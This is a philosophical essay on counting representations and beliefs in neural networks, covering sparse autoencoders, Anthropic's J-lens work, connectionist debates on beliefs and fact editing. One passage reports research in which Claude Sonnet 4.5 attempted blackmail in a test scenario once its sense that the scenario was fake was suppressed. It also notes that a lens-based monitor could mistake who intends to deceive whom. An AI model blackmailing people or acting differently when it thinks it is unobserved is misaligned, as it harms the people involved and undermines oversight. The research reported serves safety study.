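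### A latent for "progress" that promotes "whilst"

An effect-based label and a consumer theory don't necessarily assign the same content. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that writes and tests separate labels for a latent's causes and effects. Both labels passed the team's tests for 215 latents in Gemma-2 2B, but they differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. This might suggest that cause and use usually conflict.

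But in most of these cases the two labels were sensibly connected. One latent is active on text about tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. On a causal theory, it represents tourism. A consumer theorist could agree, because promoting destinations helps prediction when the text is about tourism. The state need not represent the names, which are part of the response to it. Similarly, writing "school" is a good response to the information that the previous word was "primary". Liu and colleagues put 63.7% of the latents in this connected group, so only about 7%, or 15 latents, had two well-supported labels with no clear connection.

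One of those 15 is active on "progress" and related forms, and promotes British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Suppose it activates on the word "progress" in an American newspaper. On a causal theory the activation is correct, because it represents that word and the word is there. If later layers use the latent to adjust the network's predictions to British English, then on a consumer theory the same activation, with the same effects, means something like *this text is British*, which is false.

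The consumer theorist could also reply that the British effect may be an accident, perhaps because the latent's direction overlaps with another that the network uses for British spelling. An effect that never helped prediction would not explain why later layers respond to the latent as they do, so it would not determine the content. To test this, researchers could remove the latent and compare how much worse the network predicts British and American texts that contain "progress". If predictions worsened more on the British texts, and mainly for British forms, that would support the British interpretation. If they worsened on neither, the steering result would be a poor guide to how the network uses the latent, because steering shows what later layers *can* do with a state, often at values higher than usual.

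### Whether use also settles the count

So far the latent has been taken as given and only its content has been in question. Use may also help to decide whether a researcher should count two latents as one vehicle. Return to the layer that stores red and square along separate directions, with values *r* and *s*, and suppose that a later neuron computes

ReLU(*r* + *s* − 1)

| *r* | *s* | Output |
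|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron is inactive when either feature occurs alone at its usual strength. Its output depends only on the sum, so it can't distinguish a red square from an unusually strong red. If every later component also gave *r* and *s* equal weight, the difference between the two values could never affect what the network does. That would be a strong case for one vehicle, with the value *r* + *s*, even if an SAE had separate, accurately labeled latents for red and square. A single later component that responded to red alone would undermine that case.

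Ablation alone would not establish that only the sum matters. With this neuron, removing either red or square from a red square stops the response. If the constant were 0.5 instead of 1, removing either one would only weaken the response, and removing both would stop it. The first result suggests that both parts are necessary, and the second that each can partly substitute for the other, but both neurons depend on the same sum. A better test is to lower *r* and raise *s* by the same amount. If this changes no later component's behaviour, whatever the starting values, the network uses only the sum.

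Evidence from use can also support counting two vehicles without supporting the SAE's two latents as those vehicles. Suppose one later component reads *r* + *s* and another reads *r* − *s*. Together they use all the information in both values, but neither reads red or square alone. The sum and the difference would then be better candidates for the vehicles than the latents. In a large network, the number of independent quantities that later components read may be uninformative. For example, if the reading directions of GPT-2 small's neurons span its whole residual stream, that number is 768, however many features the stream holds in superposition.

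The closest experimental evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). In one task, Gemma-2 2B had to find a set of trigger words in a prompt and produce the label the prompt had earlier assigned to it. The team identified nine latents in one sparse autoencoder that were active on nearly all the prompts. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

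The nine latents matter as a group. But Hoang and colleagues didn't report accuracy after removing each one alone, and they note that some may not be necessary. The result is compatible with nine vehicles, with one vehicle that the SAE has split into nine, and with many numbers in between. Absorption also makes it risky to treat latents as the units in such a test, because the network can use information about a general property while the latent for that property is inactive.

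Hoang and colleagues removed latents one at a time to see how their effects on the output varied between contexts, and found that consistent effects were rare. Across three SAEs, only three of the 239 latents selected for tasks such as copying changed the logits in roughly the same direction each time. Among the 10,632 latents selected for information about a city's country, 25 did.

The other latents don't necessarily have a different role in every context. A latent that helps to copy a word promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it changes the logits in different directions, but its role is the same in both. Counting by output effects would divide this latent into as many vehicles as there are words to copy. To count by use, researchers need to describe the operation that later layers perform, such as copying, which they can do more or less specifically.

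### When later components use a state differently

Another objection is that a network has many consumers. One later component may respond to red alone and another only to red squares, so use would support two vehicles for the first component and one for the second. Similarly, a regional sorting office may need only the first half of a British postcode, while the local delivery office uses all of the same code to find a street.

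Real latents also seem to matter more to some downstream components than to others. Liu and Deng found that many latents have a specialised role in at least one attention head of the next layer, but each in only a few heads. The same latent may also promote particular tokens. Its effect on one head can therefore be a poor guide to what the rest of the network does with it, and a label based on the network's output may miss both that effect and the latent's other uses.

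A representationalist could count every distinction that any later component uses. In the example, red and square would be separate vehicles because at least one component responds to red alone, and the component for red squares would use both. This gives one count for the whole network, but a single component with almost no effect on behaviour could increase the count. Ignoring such components would avoid that, but it would require another threshold for how much effect a component must have.

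The alternative is to count vehicles relative to a consumer, so that the same activation contains two vehicles for one component and only one for another. A pragmatist about vehicles could accept this. Someone who follows Fodor would find it harder to accept, because the claim that a system has an internal state with a given content would be incomplete until we named the component that uses that state.

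Rosa Cao's *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012) suggests a different way to identify the consumer, arguing that a signal has meaning only for a receiver that can gain something by acting on it and can respond to it flexibly. A whole organism meets these conditions, but a single neuron barely does. If the same is true of artificial networks, a later neuron or attention head is not a full consumer, and content depends on whether the network as a whole succeeds. Different responses by its components would then not imply different contents. But the network's success depends on the entire activation, so this approach makes it harder to say which part of the activation carries which content.

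## From active features to beliefs

Even a correct list of a network's parts and their contents would not be a list of its beliefs. Latents for "Paris", "France" and "capital" could all be active while a model reads "Paris is the capital of France", "Is Paris the capital of France?" or "Paris is not the capital of France", so the list doesn't show whether the model takes Paris to be the capital.

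### Binding and attitude

A list of latents leaves out binding, which is how concepts are assigned to roles in a proposition. "France defeated Germany" and "Germany defeated France" contain the same three concepts, but France and Germany switch roles. Adding a latent for negation would not solve the problem, because the list would not show what is negated. "Paris, not Lyon, is the capital" and "Lyon, not Paris, is the capital" would activate the same latents.

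It also leaves out the system's attitude to the proposition. A system can believe a proposition, intend to make it true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

A latent could in principle stand for a whole proposition, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own. One SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, while the relation "is taller than" alone yields almost 100 million propositions about 10,000 named people. A model that can handle sentences that weren't in its training data must represent most propositions by combining reusable parts.

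### What a thought log would need

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes. He proposes a thought log that would record the attitudes, with each entry containing a complete proposition and an attitude towards it. In a game of chess, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

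SAEs could supply part of this. Unlike a probe, which detects only what a researcher has chosen in advance, an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Running one on every token would produce a list of the features active at each token, from which researchers might extract a log of concepts. They would need to remove some entries. For example, a latent that is active when Claude flatters a user may reflect a tendency to flatter, which Claude could have without having a concept of flattery.

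Chalmers thinks it unlikely that SAEs alone could produce the rest of the log. It isn't obvious that they capture attitudes such as goals and probabilities, and concepts would still have to combine into propositions. For binding concepts together, Chalmers points to work by Feng and colleagues on short texts about people and where they live. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country. The third probe relies on a "binding subspace", a small set of dimensions in which the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" have matching values if Greg lives in Italy.

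If models bind concepts this way, the vehicle for "Greg lives in Italy" consists of two activations at different positions and the match between them. An SAE that decomposes one activation at a time could not include this vehicle among its latents. By Mallory's standard, the match counts as part of the vehicle only if the model uses it in some operation, such as answering a question about where Greg lives.

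Chalmers's log covers "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the current temperature and has a target. A log could therefore describe a system accurately even if the system's internal states don't divide up the way the log's entries do.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concentrate on the attitude. They look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and helps determine the model's output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs work badly for language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Models that act as agents now provide more behavioural evidence than was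 available in 2024, but that evidence still doesn't reveal the mechanism.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model should be well informed.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out as probably true.
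- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Testing for accuracy and coherence requires very few assumptions about vehicles. A researcher can feed in one sentence at a time, apply a probe to the whole activation, and compare the outputs. The probe could pass both tests regardless of how many parts the activation has.

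Uniformity requires a rule for when two occurrences are of the same vehicle. Suppose one direction separates true from false sentences about geography, and another does so for arithmetic. If they are 40 degrees apart, they would count as one direction under Paulo and Belrose's threshold for matching latents but as two under a stricter one. Herrmann and Levinstein can reasonably say that uniformity is partial in such a case, but a representationalist who wants to count vehicles needs a definite rule.

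Use presupposes that the truth mark can be separated from the rest of the activation. To test for use, a researcher changes the mark and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If the mark's direction overlaps with other directions, the intervention also changes the activation along those, which may account for the result.

None of the four standards requires a separate vehicle for each belief. A single truth direction could meet them all, because the researcher supplies the sentences and so decides where each proposition begins and ends. Ordinary text isn't divided this way. When a model reads "Paris is in France and Lyon is in Spain", it has to attach "true" to the first claim and "false" to the second, which is again a binding problem.

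### Sixty-four squares

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation and draw five conditions from them. The states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They conclude that language models meet all five. They think it is still an open question whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

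One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Chalmers notes that interventions also suggest the model represents the board. When researchers changed the activation pattern for a black disc on one square to that for a white disc, the model chose moves that suited the altered board.

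This is about as close as the evidence comes to a set of separate states with propositional contents, since researchers can read and change the network's representation of each square individually. But the researchers chose the division into squares. Goldstein and Levinstein assign truth conditions to activations, and an activation could equally be a single vehicle whose content is the whole position. A probe might also detect whether black has more discs than white, which could be a further state of the network or merely follow from the states of the squares.

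### Explicit and tacit belief

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. Dennett's example of a tacit, or implicit, belief is that zebras do not wear overcoats in the wild. Like the belief about elephants on Jupiter, it needs no token of its own, because it follows easily from explicit beliefs.

Chalmers points out that anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests restricting the log of attitudes to occurrent ones or to the most significant ones. Representationalism can allow infinitely many tacit beliefs, but there should be a definite number of explicit ones, even if nobody can discover what it is.

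The number of explicit tokens can depend on which of several rival decompositions is used. If a model accepts that there is a red square, the content "red" has its own token in a dictionary of attributes but not in one of conjunctions, although the model could still infer that something is red. The content is therefore explicit relative to the first dictionary and tacit relative to the second. If nothing about the network favours either dictionary, there is no fact about whether the content is explicit, and so no definite number of explicit tokens.

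This doesn't make it indeterminate whether the model takes something to be red, since it does so either way. That could be enough for a dispositionalist. But on Fodor's account, the causes in a train of thought are explicit tokens, so the account requires a fact about which tokens there are.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a new way to list the representations that a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude has a small, privileged set of these representations, which it can also call up on request and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The researchers take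 no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation *h* at one layer affects the final layer's activation *h′*, at the same position or a later one. The effect depends on the text, so they average it over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h′*/∂*h*

Multiplying *J* by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. An activation with a large component along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" at some point. Because *J* is averaged over contexts, these directions reflect what the model is disposed to output in general rather than what it outputs in one text. The J-space contains every activation that is a weighted sum of a few of these directions, with no negative weights.

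Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens at intermediate layers. When the Anthropic team swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

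The model can also use the same content for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to fit China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Failures were concentrated among concepts that had appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap.

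To test whether these directions are special, the team took vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5%. So the J-space contains states that the model uses when it reports and reasons, and the swaps are better evidence of that use than a successful probe could be.

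### Held in mind but not believed

A concept can appear in the lens without the model believing anything about it. When the team told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. The model had oranges in mind but no proposition about them to believe. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made that concept appear, though less often.

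Some words in the lens do look like judgements. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, "fake", "fraud" and "injection" dominated the readout, and the model left the results out of its reply. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive. After the team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

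We would expect this if those directions helped carry a belief that the scenario was artificial. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to contribute to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggests that the intervention may instead have simply stopped the model from writing such words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. Even on the first interpretation, "fake" alone doesn't specify what the model takes to be fake.

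The Anthropic team acknowledge that the lens yields a bag of concepts and leave open whether the model binds them. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on three open models, using sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. They varied the order of the names and the grammar so that neither predicted the roles. A linear probe on the full residual stream identified the roles almost perfectly. On the J-space part alone, its accuracy was close to chance and lower than on a random subspace of the same size.

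Removing the most active lens directions specifically impaired the ability to track who did what in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Claude might differ, and the lens may miss part of the workspace. But in these models, the information that turns concepts into a proposition seems to lie mostly outside the list of active lens directions. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a monitor using the lens could therefore confuse "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model".

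### A list relative to a vocabulary

In some ways, the J-lens readout is a less arbitrary list of occurrent contents than an SAE's. The model's vocabulary fixes the number of directions, so the researcher doesn't choose a dictionary size. The directions also don't depend on a random starting point, because they come from the model's weights and an average over texts. The network also processes these directions differently from others. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it doesn't do this for the output directions of individual neurons.

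Splitting an activation into these directions still requires choices. There are more directions than dimensions, so the same activation has many decompositions, and the team had to limit how many directions to use. They call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and set it at 16 in one experiment and 25 in another. The choice of 25 has some basis, since it is roughly the point at which adding another lens direction improves the reconstruction less than adding a random one would.

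A model with 25 active directions may be representing fewer than 25 contents. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, suggest in their commentary that the count is inflated because several words can describe one object or scene. Anthropic's word-list experiments support this suggestion. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the lens across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list consisted of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few words, including animals it had not yet reached. The researchers attribute this to the model using many word directions to represent the category.

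The vocabulary can also make the list too short. "Prompt injection" has no single token, so it appears as two separate words. In another of the commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space" made of the concepts the model actually works with. The W-space might have one representation for "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien", which are different tokens, and another for "sheepdog", which may not be a token. Nanda, who reproduced the main results on another model, also doesn't consider the lens "canonical", but regards it as a useful approximation to the model's working memory.

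Anthropic's data also support this. In the early part of the middle layers, the network amplified the SAE latents most closely aligned with the J-space even more than it amplified the lens directions. The team think this suggests that such latents may be closer to the real workspace. So the privileged set is probably a fact about the model, while its division into words reflects the vocabulary. Adding directions for phrases, as the team have begun to do, would fill some gaps, but someone would have to decide which phrases to include.

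Even an ideal vocabulary would cover only part of what the model represents. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The network evidently had at least two states that carried information about the language, one for answering questions and another for writing, and the researchers had changed only the first. The lens would list one content although there are at least two vehicles, much like the duplicates of a belief in Mandelbaum and Ballarini's models of memory.

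## Beliefs stored in the same weights

An activation lasts only while a network is processing its input, but a standing belief persists when it isn't in use. Whatever a network keeps between uses must be in its weights. Yet the same weights help produce many different answers, so it is unclear whether any part of them could be the vehicle of a particular belief. Philosophers argued about this in the 1990s, using a network small enough to print on a page.

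### Propositional modularity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no such things as beliefs. Their argument begins with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They say it is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have content and help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

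Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay as they were. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this can't be strictly true, since someone who forgets a specific fact usually also loses some more general beliefs that follow from it. But Egan accepts that folk psychology is committed to something close to modularity.

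The causal part of the definition is more demanding. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train home. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. Either belief alone would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about whether Clouseau used the hotel belief, the train belief or both.

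In a semantic network, an older kind of computer model of memory, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can therefore delete one node without changing the others, and can check which nodes were active during a search.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with Network A, which they trained to judge 16 propositions, ten true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases in total. Each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

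The network also gave sensible answers to propositions outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". These answers come from the same 73 numbers as its answers to the propositions in the training set, and nothing in the weights marks some as stored and others as inferred. This complicates the distinction between explicit and tacit belief.

The network uses many weights, biases and hidden units to compute each answer, and it reuses each of them for many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part of the network represents any one proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" contributed to the network's answer to "Cats have fur".

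They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node, but the weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the difference looked like the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe and use in a scientific law. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, but they would not form one in a theory built on such networks.

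The argument applies only to networks that spread information widely, have hidden units with no clear individual meaning, and are meant as theories of thinking itself rather than of how the brain implements it. Critics, including Daniel Dennett, doubted that such networks could ever handle thousands of propositions. Language models have removed that doubt, so the conditional claim matters more now than it did in 1990.

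### Shared storage without lost identity

The word *distributed* can refer to composition, in which a representation is built from reusable parts, or to superposition. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* separates the two. Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, treats superposition as the essential one. He defines a representation as superposed if the same resources represent several contents at once, so that a single point in the space of possible states stands for all of them. Network A's weights fit this definition well, but fitting it doesn't imply that the contents have lost their separate identities.

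Paul Smolensky's work on storing structured information in networks gives a condition for getting the items back. Suppose that a memory consists of two numbers. It stores an item of strength *a* by adding *a* times the pattern (1, 1), and an item of strength *b* by adding *b* times the pattern (1, 2):

*m* = (*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*)

Both numbers depend on both items, but each item can still be recovered. Subtracting the first number from the second gives *b*, and doubling the first and subtracting the second gives *a*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the memory is (3, 4). Subtracting (1, 2) erases the second item and leaves (2, 2), and the same two rules then give 2 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The items are therefore functionally discrete even though they share all their storage.

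Exact recovery is possible for any strengths if the patterns are linearly independent. A third item with the pattern (2, 3) would violate this condition, because adding it once has the same effect as raising *a* and *b* by 1 each. Superposed activations can avoid this limit if few features are active at a time, but a memory has to hold all its items at once.

Ramsey and colleagues printed their network's codes, so this condition can be applied to it. The 16 codes span only six dimensions, so they are far from independent. For example, the code for "Dogs have fur" equals the code for "Dogs have paws" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Cats have paws". Any change to the input weights or hidden biases that alters what the hidden units receive for "Dogs have fur" must therefore alter what they receive for at least one of the other three. The network's answers might stay the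 same, since the output only has to be above 0.9 for true or below 0.1 for false. The codes depend on each other because they are built from shared parts, such as the code for dogs that appears in every proposition about dogs. This sharing also helps the network generalise, so a better design would not simply remove it.

The code for "Fish have eggs" switches on two input units, the ninth and tenth, that are off for all 16 original propositions. An engineer could set the eight weights leading from those units so that "eggs" had exactly the same effect on the hidden units as "scales". Network A would then classify "Fish have eggs" as true, and its outputs for the other 16 propositions would stay exactly the same. Adding the belief therefore didn't require the widespread differences between Networks A and B, which result from how Network B was trained.

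This weakens the comparison between the two networks, but it doesn't give the new belief a separate vehicle. The eight weights would also make the network reject "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", because it rejects the claims that dogs and cats have scales. The weights store something closer to "eggs go with scales" than to a proposition about fish.

### Looking for beliefs in the activations

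One early reply to the critics was that a belief might be found in the pattern of activation across the hidden units rather than in the weights. When Network A judges "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes.

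One could identify the standing belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts when the pattern is absent, as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues object that these dispositions aren't separate causes. The same weights underlie the disposition to respond in one way to the train and in another way to the hotel, so nothing corresponds to Clouseau using one belief and leaving the other idle. Egan replies that classical theories also analyse many standing beliefs as dispositions, so they don't treat standing and occurrent beliefs alike either. That is fair, but Fodor's theory is at least meant to provide separate tokens for the beliefs that take part in a given train of thought.

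Andy Clark appealed to clusters of activations. The hidden activations of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants. Versions trained from different starting weights formed similar clusters, although their final weights were very different. Such networks can therefore have something in common that a science could describe, contrary to the objection that they form a jumble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea later treated such clusters as the vehicles themselves. But the clusters group states that occur during processing, so they don't identify a part of the weights that holds one belief while the network is idle.

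Clark also proposed a way to identify which beliefs are causes without finding a separate part for each. A belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would have dialled without believing that cats have fur, but not without believing that there had been a crash. Stich uses the Clouseau example to object to this test in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Suppose that Clouseau reached his conclusion using the train belief and not the hotel belief. Without the train belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test then wrongly implies that the train belief was not a cause.

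Smolensky defended the idea that networks with the same belief share a property of their weights. The simplest case is a network with no hidden units, which accepts a proposition with the code *x* if

*w* · *x* > *t*

where *w* is the list of weights and *t* is a threshold. All the networks that accept the proposition lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights, however different they look. "Accepts that dogs have fur" is then a perfectly good mathematical property. In a joint reply to Clark and Smolensky, Stich and Ted Warfield maintained that neither had found the states that folk psychology needs. Against this version of Smolensky's proposal, the objection seems right. All objects heavier than a kilogram share a property, but they needn't share a part, and a network's position relative to a boundary is a fact about all its weights together.

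Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel challenged the causal claim with what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. Ramsey objected that none of the model's features is both causally discrete and truly distributed. The same objection applies to the eight egg weights, because they are a local addition to a distributed network. It doesn't apply to the two-number memory, because each item affects both numbers and can still be removed by itself. A network can therefore be both distributed and discrete, though whether a given trained network is both remains an empirical question.

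Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

Egan thinks that no such code is needed. The argument's premise, that no separate structure represents a proposition, doesn't justify its conclusion that the proposition's representation can't be a cause. A geneticist can say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia even if the complex of molecules that makes up the gene has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. In Egan's view, folk psychology includes the claim that beliefs are discrete causes but no claim about how they are realised.

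This reply still works as a defence of belief, but it is less useful to a representationalist who wants to count vehicles, because it allows beliefs to be discrete even when nothing in the network is. Stich also came to doubt the last step of the original argument, which infers that beliefs don't exist if folk psychology is wrong about how they are stored. Folk psychology may be wrong about something real, as early astronomers were wrong about the planets, and Stich suspects that whether beliefs exist may then have no determinate answer.

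### Editing one fact in a language model

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried something close to Henry's nap on language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) began by locating where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name so the model lost the answer, then restored its original internal states one at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the name was especially effective at recovering the answer, and the feed-forward blocks in those layers seemed to account for much of the effect.

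They then treated one matrix *W* in such a block as a memory that turns a key *k*, representing the subject, into a value *v*, representing what the model recalls about it. To write a new fact with the key *k*\* and the value *v*\*, their method, ROME, changes the matrix to

*W′* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ

ROME scales the list *u* so that its dot product with *k*\* is 1, which makes the edited matrix return *v*\* exactly when given *k*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) multiplied by the dot product of *u* and *k*. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to keep those dot products small on average. It can't make them all zero unless *k*\* is linearly independent of the other keys, which is Smolensky's condition again. GPT-2 XL's matrix has 6,400 inputs, so at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent.

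The edit can change all ten million or so weights in the matrix, yet two lists totaling 8,000 numbers describe it completely. A widespread difference between two networks can therefore have a simple structure that nobody would see by inspecting individual weights. Ramsey and colleagues were too quick to infer from scattered differences that there was no such structure.

After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one on about 96% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. But the edits worked in only one direction. For example, changing which city the model gives for a landmark doesn't change which landmark it names when asked about the city, so what a person would regard as one belief seems to need two edits.

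Other researchers found further reasons not to equate the edited matrix with the belief. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the places where restoring activity recovered a fact poorly predicted which layers were best to edit. An edit can evidently override a fact without removing the state that stored it. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits also changed the facts that depend on the edited one. If a model learns that someone has a new parent, its answers about siblings should change too. The editing methods often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

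Editing gives mixed support to modularity. A researcher can change one of a model's answers while leaving most others alone, but a person who changed a belief would normally revise some of their other beliefs too. The edit may have added a new association without changing the state or states that carried the old one. The Dallas example, in which several neurons for Texas and for Austin contributed to one answer, also suggests that a recalled fact needn't have a single location.

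### Dividing the weights into components

An edit adds a piece that the researcher has designed. Parameter decomposition instead tries to find the pieces that training put there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, or components:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads one direction from its input (*v*) and writes one direction to its output (*u*). Many sets of components add up to the same matrix, so the method also requires that the network need as few components as possible on any one input.

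For each input, small auxiliary networks estimate the *causal importance* of every component, a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, so a component with an importance of 1 doesn't change, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, even to zero. Training adjusts the components and the estimates to keep the network's output the same under this random scaling, while a penalty pushes the importances down. A component can therefore count as unimportant only if the network does equally well without it.

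The team tested the method on small networks whose workings they already knew. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found five components, one for each feature's direction. Two components could have added up to the model's weight matrix, but the network would then have needed both for nearly every input. The method also recovered the expected components in other toy models, and was less sensitive to its settings than an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition.

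These components are better candidates for standing vehicles than anything in the activations. They persist when the network is idle, and we can tell from the importances whether each one mattered on a particular occasion. They are also the sort of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist. But they are mechanisms, and a mechanism needn't have a whole proposition as its content, any more than the egg weights did.

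### Is the division of weights more nearly unique?

An SAE can represent a red square with a latent of its own, whatever later layers do, and a larger dictionary makes this easier. But consider a linear layer that passes its input on unchanged, with red as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), and suppose that any change in its output would matter later. This layer can't have a component for red squares in addition to one for red alone and one for square alone, however many components the researcher allows. If the third component is unnecessary for red alone, it must add nothing when the input is (1, 0). If it is also unnecessary for square alone, it must add nothing for (0, 1). Because the layer is linear, the third component then adds nothing for a red square, (1, 1), either.

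The components also have to add up to the actual weights, so adding a nonzero component means changing at least one of the others. An SAE, by contrast, can gain a latent without changing the rest of its dictionary.

The division still depends on the inputs, however. The same layer has another pair of components, one that reads and writes the sum of the two values and one that does the same for their difference:

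| Input | Needed with "red" and "square" | Needed with "sum" and "difference" |
|---|---|---|
| Red alone, (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Square alone, (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Both pairs add up to the same weights. Suppose some inputs are red squares and the rest have one feature each. The first pair needs fewer components on average if fewer than half the inputs are red squares, and the second pair needs fewer if more than half are. The text chosen for the decomposition could therefore change which vehicles it finds in a finished network. The network's own training data would be a principled choice, though the text a model processes in use may be very different.

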